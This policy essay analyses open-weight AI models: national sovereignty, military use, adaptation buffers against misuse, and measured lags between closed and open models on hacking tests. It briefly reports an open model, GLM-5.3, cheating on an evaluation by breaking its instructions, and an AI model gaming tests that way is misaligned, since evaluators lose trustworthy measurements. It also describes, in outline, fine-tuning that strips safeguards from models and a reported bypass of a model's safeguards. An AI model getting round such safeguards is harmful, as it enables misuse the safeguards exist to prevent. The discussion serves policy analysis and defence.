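A second supplier offers less protection if the same government can stop both. According to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. Woodward and Rogoyski concluded from the June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models that even allies can lose access within days. They compare AI with GPS. The possibility that Washington could deny the GPS signal in a crisis was enough to make Europe build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo.

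Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, applies this argument to poorer countries in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The paper cites a study that found public cloud data centers in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors AI needs. Most governments can't train a frontier model, but they can send their data to a foreign company or use ordinary servers to run a smaller open model that somebody else has already paid to train.

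Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for the kinds of independence a country might buy:

| What the country would control | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Computers at home that run open or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| An open model adapted to a national language or field | Less than $10 million per model |
| Staff and tests to judge and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
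| A new frontier model in late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion per model |

Governments that rely on open models need hardware to run them. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model takes dozens of specialized chips. Governments may also lose access to new versions. China could forbid its companies to publish them, and the United States could restrict which foreign models American companies and allies may use. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store copies in their own countries and build enough computing capacity to run them.

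Gomes also argues that restrictions push people toward unsupervised channels. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that some people evade bans, but to show that bans fail, Gomes would also need to know how many people they deterred.

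Gomes concedes that the open weights that give a country independence also let anyone remove a model's safeguards. Researchers whom Gomes cites did this to Llama-2, an open model, by fine-tuning it. Withholding weights doesn't fully prevent this, because the same method worked on a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, with only ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can monitor or close that service, and nobody can do the same for a downloaded model.

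Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, held a workshop in June 2026. Its summary, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, describes most countries as wanting freedom to choose rather than complete self-sufficiency. "Good enough" models could meet many of their needs, though these countries may want frontier models for a few special purposes. Large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases have played little part in their debates because dependence seems more urgent to them.

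To be independent, a country therefore needs to hold a model's weights, but for most purposes it doesn't need the most advanced models. A rule against publishing the most dangerous models would leave most of that independence intact. The government that wrote the rule would regain some control over future models, but it couldn't take back the ones that countries had already stored. If Washington can't cut a country off, that country is safer from American pressure and Washington has less influence over it, so whether this is good for security depends on whose security one means.

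### Inspection and military use

The signatories compare open models to open-source software, which programmers around the world can read and repair. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can work out what a model will do by reading its billions of weights. With the weights, outsiders can still run as many tests as they like, measure what happens inside the model, and check how easily further training removes its safeguards. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that developers have become less open about their training data, which makes it harder to explain why a model behaves as it does. If someone corrects a flaw, the correction protects only users who install it.

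Published weights let critics test a model even if its developer would never have invited them. Some inspection is possible without publication, but it depends on the developer granting access. British and American government testers, for example, published an assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They compared it with closed American models that they had tested with some safeguards switched off.

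Armed forces have other reasons to want open models. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists several for the Pentagon: more competition between suppliers, easier maintenance, models that run on the military's own systems, and specialized tools that commercial developers overlook. The paper compares model weights with the technical data needed to maintain aircraft. The US Army had rejected a $3.6 billion cheaper bid for a new aircraft, partly to get full access to such data. Without a model's weights, the military can't hire another company to retrain it when conditions change.

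CSIS called its evidence preliminary and asked for measurements of the costs. American policy has since moved in the same direction. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

However, an army needs to possess the weights, and a closed developer could provide them under a contract. The army would then control its own copy, and its adversaries wouldn't automatically receive the same model. CSIS thought developers were unlikely to let other companies modify their weights. Publishing the weights has an advantage over a private contract, because many outside developers learn to adapt the model and more companies can compete to maintain it. But the strongest open model of July 2026 was Chinese, and Marks wants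 the United States to develop its own alternatives. The military's interest is therefore a better argument for buying weights than for publishing them. An army may also need frontier capability for some tasks, but that doesn't justify giving everyone the same capability.

### Where to draw the line

Amodei, writing for Anthropic, and the signatories disagree less than their public dispute suggests. Amodei supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities, and the signatories accept rigorous testing and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The two positions are close if those are harms that tests reveal before release. But if the harms must already have happened, the protections would come too late, because the signatories admit that nobody can recall the weights.

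Start-ups would be among the first affected by a strict limit. Two days before the industry letter, the Little Tech Association, a start-up group, sent the US government a letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the letter cites a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, in which nearly half of respondents ran most of their live services on open-weight models. The group wants safeguards to depend on a model's capabilities, its users and how they deploy it, not on whether its weights are public.

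It also observes that most people will use the largest open models through cloud companies, which can check who their customers are, keep records and limit use. These controls would let legitimate businesses keep much of the benefit, but wouldn't stop an attacker with enough chips to run the model privately.

A limit based on danger would be hardest to set for programming, because a model that is good at repairing software may also be good at breaking into it. How much the public would lose from a limit could depend on whether wider access to such models helps defenders more than attackers.

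Even a well-chosen limit might not last. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer would need only about an eighth as much computing power to match a model that a government had held back.

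## The case for preparing before capabilities spread

A limit that lasts only a year or two can still be worth having if people use the time to prepare. This is the basis of a third position, whose supporters accept that powerful models will help some attackers but doubt that anyone can keep such models scarce for long. They want governments and companies to find out early what attackers will soon be able to do and to have defenses ready in time.

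### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this preparation time the adaptation buffer. It starts when a dangerous capability is clearly coming, often because a frontier developer has just achieved it, and ends when the capability is widely available. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls much the same period in cybersecurity a "defender's window."

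The buffer exists because the first developer pays far more for a capability than later ones do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The computing power to train it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to develop when it first appears, and the computing power it requires halves every eight months, an estimate Woodward and Rogoyski cite. At constant chip prices, a later developer would pay $12.5 million after two years, $1.6 million after four and about $200,000 after six. Attackers may not have to wait that long, because they need only one developer to publish a comparable model.

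The buffer can also end at different times for different attackers. A criminal group might rent the dozens of chips that a model like Kimi K3 requires, while a lone attacker might have to wait for a version that runs at home. Toner thinks that within only a couple of years, a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip.

### Why lasting nonproliferation gets harder

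Toner wrote partly in response to Hendrycks and colleagues. She agrees that terrorists will try to use AI for attacks and that a single success could be catastrophic, but she disagrees that the answer is to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely.

Her main reason is that restricting the frontier differs greatly from restricting a fixed capability. The frontier gets more expensive every year, so few organizations can reach it and governments can keep track of them. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage, gets cheaper every year. A government that wanted to restrict it would at first have to watch a few data centers, then many small companies, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer.

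Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but would end up investigating anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective, which is why she considers lasting nonproliferation both unworkable and authoritarian.

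This is a strong argument against a permanent ban, but it doesn't rule out a short one. Toner supports delaying the open release of new capabilities. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view, and that they invite needless opposition by implying that they want a permanent ban.

She is also open to controls on advanced chips if their purpose is to limit how many developers can reach the frontier. Her argument is therefore a much better response to the fear of terrorists and criminals than to Amodei's greater fear, that an authoritarian state will build the strongest models.

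### The nuclear comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to the nuclear comparison more broadly in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium qualify. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

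AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and weapons are the most important use of nuclear technology in international politics. Companies and governments can use AI in almost any kind of work, so the public would lose more from limits on it.

Even an old and crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the idea unproven.

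The argument that AI's value increases gradually is more convincing for armies than for terrorists. An army with a slightly weaker model has a slightly weaker tool. But a novice who gets just enough help to make a dangerous pathogen has crossed a threshold, as a country does with its first nuclear bomb. Horowitz and Kahn think it is still uncertain whether AI gives novices that help.

They suggest learning from bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, including the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency keeps new drugs off the market until their makers show they are safe and effective, so this example is stricter than it sounds.

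In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add that governments had to build the system of nuclear controls only once, while software keeps producing new dual-use technologies. They argue that each one could lead to demands for another set of controls, until governments had permanent power over what people may build and publish.

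### What societies can change

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking its spread as given. They borrow the idea from climate policy, which distinguishes cutting emissions from preparing for a warmer world. A flood wall, for example, protects a town whether or not other countries cut their emissions.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm as a series of steps in which a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the attack succeeds, and the damage grows. Restrictions on models are meant to interrupt the first two steps, and adaptation the other three. In a cyberattack on a power grid, for example, police cooperation may discourage attackers (avoidance), AI tools may find and repair the flaws the attackers need (defense), and backup generators may keep a hospital running if the attack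 succeeds (remedy). The generators help no matter which AI model the attackers used, or whether they used one at all.

In biology, adaptation can include limits on physical materials. Toner favors screening orders for synthetic DNA, as do Kapoor and Narayanan. Screening can still stop an attacker who already has a capable model.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They call the ability to do this resilience. Adaptation can be slow; societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The framework is a way to find possible defenses, and Bernardi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that any particular one would succeed.

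### A worked example

Suppose a capability spreads L months after it first appears, and a defense takes D months to put in place. If defenders start as soon as the capability appears, people are exposed for D−L months when D is greater than L. Otherwise, the defense is ready in time.

For hacking, six months is a reasonable value of L. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure.

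Some software companies can get patches out well within that time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found that Mozilla took a median of 19 days to release 18 Firefox security fixes after writing them. Once a Windows patch is released, Microsoft's automatic update service for companies typically takes a week to offer it to 90% of devices. Many organizations are slower. CyberScoop reports that the median time to fully patch flaws on a US government list of known exploited vulnerabilities was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier.

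Industrial equipment takes far longer to replace. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives the equipment's usual lifetime as 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. The table also includes a vaccine program, which is assumed to take 12 months and is given the same lag as hacking for comparison. The last column shows the effect of a restriction that delays the spread by another year.

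| Defense | Time needed (D) | Exposure if L is 6 months | Exposure if L is 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a Firefox patch | 19 days | None | None |
| Patching at a typical organization | 43 days | None | None |
| Vaccine program | 12 months (assumed) | 6 months | None |
| Replacement of industrial equipment | 10–15 years | 9.5–14.5 years | 8.5–13.5 years |

The extra year would remove all the exposure in the vaccine example, but only about a tenth or less for industrial equipment. Companies replace equipment gradually, so not every machine would be exposed for the whole period. If a company's machines each last 12 years and their ages are evenly spread, it replaces about 4% of them in six months.

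The patch figures are too optimistic in one respect. The organizations in CyberScoop's report fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, so many systems would remain exposed even after a long buffer. New flaws will also keep appearing after the capability has spread. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The buffer is therefore most useful for clearing the backlog of old flaws, and defenders will have to patch faster permanently after it ends.

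Nobody can design a vaccine for a new pathogen before knowing what the pathogen is, so that work may not start until after an attack. Governments can use the buffer for more general preparations. Toner suggests antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly increase production, stocks of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring.

When defenders start matters as much as the length of the lag. If forecasters see a capability coming F months before it appears, and defenders begin then, the exposure falls to D−L−F months. Six months' warning would be enough to finish the vaccine program in the table on time. But if defenders begin only when the capability has already spread, they are exposed for all D months, however long the lag was. For this reason, Toner values early tests of how much models help people make biological weapons. She thinks the buffer for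 known pathogens had already begun in 2025.

### When defenses take years

The main objection to this position is that some defenses take years, while the lag before capabilities spread is only months. Industrial equipment is also often slow to patch. NIST explains that operators have to test each update thoroughly and plan shutdowns days or weeks ahead.

Toner accepts that preparation may fail. Very fast progress could bring several threats at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. In that case there might be no buffer. The lag has also shortened, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports the UK institute's warning that this leaves defenders less time.

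A weaker defense can sometimes be ready sooner. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, recommends "compensating controls" for systems that operators can't patch without disrupting essential services. A water company might separate an old pump controller from the rest of its network. That could take weeks instead of years, though NIST warns that isolation alone is no longer enough, because industrial systems are increasingly connected. D is therefore the time needed for the quickest adequate defense.

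Another reply is staged release, in which a developer gives a few users access to a model before releasing it more widely. Z.ai did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model trained to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400.

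The two-week delay was shorter than the median of 19 days that Mozilla needed just to release a finished patch. So it gave defenders a chance to find flaws, but probably not enough time to fix most of them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

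Özcan and colleagues propose an intermediate stage for open-weight models, in which only verified researchers could download the most dangerous ones, as with some medical databases. This works only if no researcher passes the weights on. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. Letting researchers use a model without downloading it is safer, but gives them less freedom to study it. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some models may never be safe enough for open release, in which case a staged release would turn into lasting nonproliferation.

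### Early access for defenders

A developer can also shorten D by giving defenders better tools. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes a program that gives organizations more access to its cyber models the more OpenAI trusts them, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing has a similar purpose. In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presents this as a way to put defenders ahead, and adds that other companies have since released open-weight models only a few months behind.

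Many of the organizations most at risk can't use cyber AI models on their own. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the staff to run them. OpenAI plans to reach these organizations through outside security companies, which then become responsible for preventing misuse. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for essential services. OpenAI also sells these tools, so it gains customers if the program succeeds.

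In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that even this kind of selective access makes people less safe. There are far more defenders than attackers, and defenders can check software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization, and they tend to avoid closed models because the developers monitor them. Saxe would therefore make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring, and release more open models.

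Saxe's objection fits the worked example. A restriction may delay the spread to attackers, which increases L, but it may also deprive defenders of useful tools, which increases D. The restriction reduces exposure only if it adds more to L than to D. Selective access is meant to do this, but it will fail if the developer approves defenders too slowly or leaves out those who most need help.

### When a temporary restriction is justified

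Governments can also delay a release by law or by order. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a test for when such an intervention is "extraordinary" and so needs an especially strong justification. They look at whether it:

- acts on harm that officials expect, instead of harm that has already happened;
- limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the developer of a tool that somebody else might misuse;
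- bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the case for it must be, especially if a less restrictive measure would also work. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as modest, and voluntary testing before release as milder still. They think well-designed testing could give defenders useful time. Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests would have the first two features, but it would lack the third if a legislature passed it.

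The test shows how strong a justification needs to be, but not whether a government has one. A rule against publishing a model that could help start a pandemic would be precautionary, and would restrict people who mean no harm. It might still be justified, because millions of people could die if the government waited for evidence of harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which they say doesn't impose costs on AI companies, but taxpayers, hospitals and utilities have to pay for much of it. It also requires legislators, agencies and local organizations to work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this. A president can restrict a few companies much more quickly, so restriction may be tempting even when preparation would do more good.

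The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for 18 days shows how hard it is to restrict models that people already use. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says Amazon had told White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. The order was precautionary and covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no practical way to comply except by withdrawing both models, so its customers lost access, including those who used the models for defense. The executive branch issued the order alone, although export controls are an established legal power.

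## How far and how fast frontier capabilities spread

The June 2026 order kept Anthropic's Mythos 5 off the market for 18 days. In early November, about five months after that model first appeared, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in British tests of attacks on simulated company networks. This lag determines how much a restriction on a closed model achieves and how long defenders have to prepare.

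### The British tests of July 2026

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on the same hacking tasks as earlier closed models. It measured each open model's lag as the time between its release and the release of the closed model with the most similar results.

The first part consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, breaking into websites and cryptography. Eighteen were suited to people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 to apprentices, and 19 to practitioners with three to ten years' experience, while eight required an expert. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which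 was five months older.

The second part was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, each depending on the ones before, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts, starting with access to the network. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, so its overall result was similar to that of Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

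AISI's overall figure of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag was six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper at their developers' list prices. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so real costs may differ.

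These comparisons make open models look especially cheap because the Opus models were expensive flagships. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar overall ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above.

AISI has few simulated network attacks, so it considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks. The simulations have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. When a model stalls, the testers can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the open models to perform their best, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

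The most important limit of AISI's July results was that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched were older than Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. The July results couldn't show whether open models would soon make the same jump.

### After the jump of April 2026

In July 2026, Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each known flaw, a model has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

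The gap was widest on the hardest tasks. The leading American models achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did not achieve it for any. In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

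The security company Irregular reports a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of tasks.

However, Kimi K3 came out only three months after the April jump. With a lag of four to seven months, a comparable open model would be expected between August and November, so the wide gap in ability at Kimi K3's release is not evidence that the lag had grown.

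Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They describe the same kind of ability, but not necessarily the same level. Barry, at the research group Epoch AI, rated GLM-5.3 the best open model for hacking but placed it level with closed models from six to seven months earlier, which, counting back from August, was before Mythos Preview. Some of GLM-5.3's test results may also be too high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes an evaluation by Irregular in which the model broke its instructions.

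The clearest evidence that open models had caught up after the jump came in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger protection. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that on one of these networks, which had real-time antivirus software, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once. Neither model completed the hardest network.

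Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so one of the two models could still be much better than the other. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July, while the models anyone can download had become more capable. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

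### Different tests, different lags

Estimates of the lag in general ability vary even more. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in its earlier estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another index and finds that several leading open models were roughly two to six months behind on the day their weights came out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in December, was 175.

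The table compares results for three Chinese models.

| Open model | Tests | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests chosen by DeepSeek | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | British short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US government's general tests | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | British short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
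| GLM-5.2 | US government's general tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | British 32-step network attack | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index used by Raschka | Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New British network attacks | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

CAISI's general estimates come from a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the model's chance of solving the task rises with ability minus difficulty. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

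Yet the two models scored 90% and 96% on a test of graduate-level science questions. Both scores are near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show. This may help explain why people disagree so much about China's progress. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* contrasts David Sacks's estimate of a six- to nine-month American lead with the finding in Stanford's AI Index that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality.

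The same lag in months also leaves a model further behind when the frontier is moving quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. At a doubling every eight months, a model six months behind can complete tasks about 60% as long as the frontier model can. If the length doubled every four months, that figure would be about 35%.

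### Why a measured lag can be too short or too long

An open model can look closer to the frontier than it is if its developer trained it to do well on public tests, or if the answers ended up in its training data. The tests DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro two months behind the frontier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, included some private ones, and found a gap of eight months. Similarly, Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42% on a private programming test, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

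Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for instance with better instructions or tools. GLM-5.2's math scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out instructions that Z.ai recommends. Users can also keep improving an open model for months after its release, so a test on the first day may not show what it will eventually be able to do.

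Release dates also make the lead hard to measure, because developers have models before their customers do. Raschka counts only closed models that were publicly available, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If so, closed developers' true lead is longer than the measured one. Chinese companies have private models too. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 24, eleven days before it published the weights. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might privately have models that are "really, really good."

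The published lag is therefore a better guide to what a criminal can download than to what the Chinese government can use. If an authoritarian state is secretly trying to build the strongest model, the lag gives only a minimum estimate of its progress.

Kimi K3 is so large, at 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), that an attacker who wanted to avoid any outside company would have to own dozens of specialized chips. Renting computing power costs much less. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 needed only about $1,000 of computing for an attack on a recent version of Firefox.

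### When small developers catch up

Toner argues that a given AI capability gets cheaper every year because chips and training methods improve. But the richest companies can combine the same improvements with their larger budgets to build stronger systems, so the frontier moves further away even as that capability spreads.

Suppose that a small developer has a hundredth of the computing power needed for today's best model, and that efficiency triples every year. The small developer will match today's best model in a little over four years. If the leading company also triples its spending every year, it will by then have about 10,000 times the small developer's effective computing power, up from 100 times today.

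*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the small developer catches up depends on how ability is measured. The paper calls a measure "meek" if the gap eventually closes and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek. For example, a success rate can't exceed 100%, so the leader eventually has almost no room to improve while the small developer keeps getting closer. Measures without an upper limit are normally mighty. The exceptions grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which rises by only 1 (in base 10) when the number of calculations increases from 10^10 to 10^100.

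The same two models can give both results. In the table, a small developer and a leading company begin with equal models that have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour. Efficiency triples every year for both, but only the leader also triples its spending. The length of task that each model has a 50% chance of completing grows with the square root of its effective computing power. These numbers are illustrative.

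| Year | Task length, small developer | Task length, leader | Success on a four-hour task, small developer | Success on a four-hour task, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 3 hours | 9 hours | 40% | 73% |
| 4 | 9 hours | 81 hours | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 27 hours | 729 hours | 90% | Over 99% |

The gap in success rates on the four-hour task widens to 33 percentage points and then shrinks, while the gap in task length keeps growing. Winning at chess against people is a real example of a measure with a limit. The best chess programs are still improving, but a cheap smartphone can already beat any human player, so the improvement no longer matters to someone who only wants to beat people.

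Some dangerous abilities resemble the four-hour task. If most of the harm becomes possible once a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, a small developer will eventually build such a model, and a richer company's better model won't matter much. Fogelson and colleagues contrast this with the number of targets an attacker can strike, the speed of attacks, and the ability to adapt to active defenders. These may have no useful upper limit, and success may depend on having a better model than the opponent. Limits on chips can therefore maintain an advantage between rivals, but can only delay the spread of an ability that is dangerous at a fixed level.

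The argument applies to the long run, and the gap may grow for years before it closes. It also assumes that efficiency improvements reach everyone. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, small developers will catch up more slowly. The gap in computing power may shrink if the leaders' revenue stops growing fast enough to pay for ever larger models.

### Chips, distillation and the Chinese developers

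The companies behind the leading Chinese open models don't have fixed budgets. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. The company's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July. Z.ai can therefore follow the frontier much more closely than the small developer in the example, if it can get enough chips.

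Chinese developers' greatest weakness is access to chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The figure for China understates the computing power Chinese companies can use, because they also rent chips in other countries.

They have nevertheless trained strong models with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train Kimi K2.5, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as many, to train GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months, it would have fallen by a factor of only about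 1.6 over that period. Distillation or unusually good engineering could explain the remaining factor of seven, but the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative, may also be wrong.

The effect of distillation is harder to measure than its scale. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies, but that count doesn't show how much the answers they collected improved their models.

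The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's uneven abilities. If Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's Fable, as American officials allege, it would have learned a lot about programming and general knowledge but little about building attacks, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests. Kimi K3's low score on ExploitBench is consistent with this explanation, but also with an ordinary lag of several months behind April's models. Kimi K3.1 Pro later succeeded against simulated networks, which shows that a Chinese developer could make up much of the difference, whether or not it used distillation.

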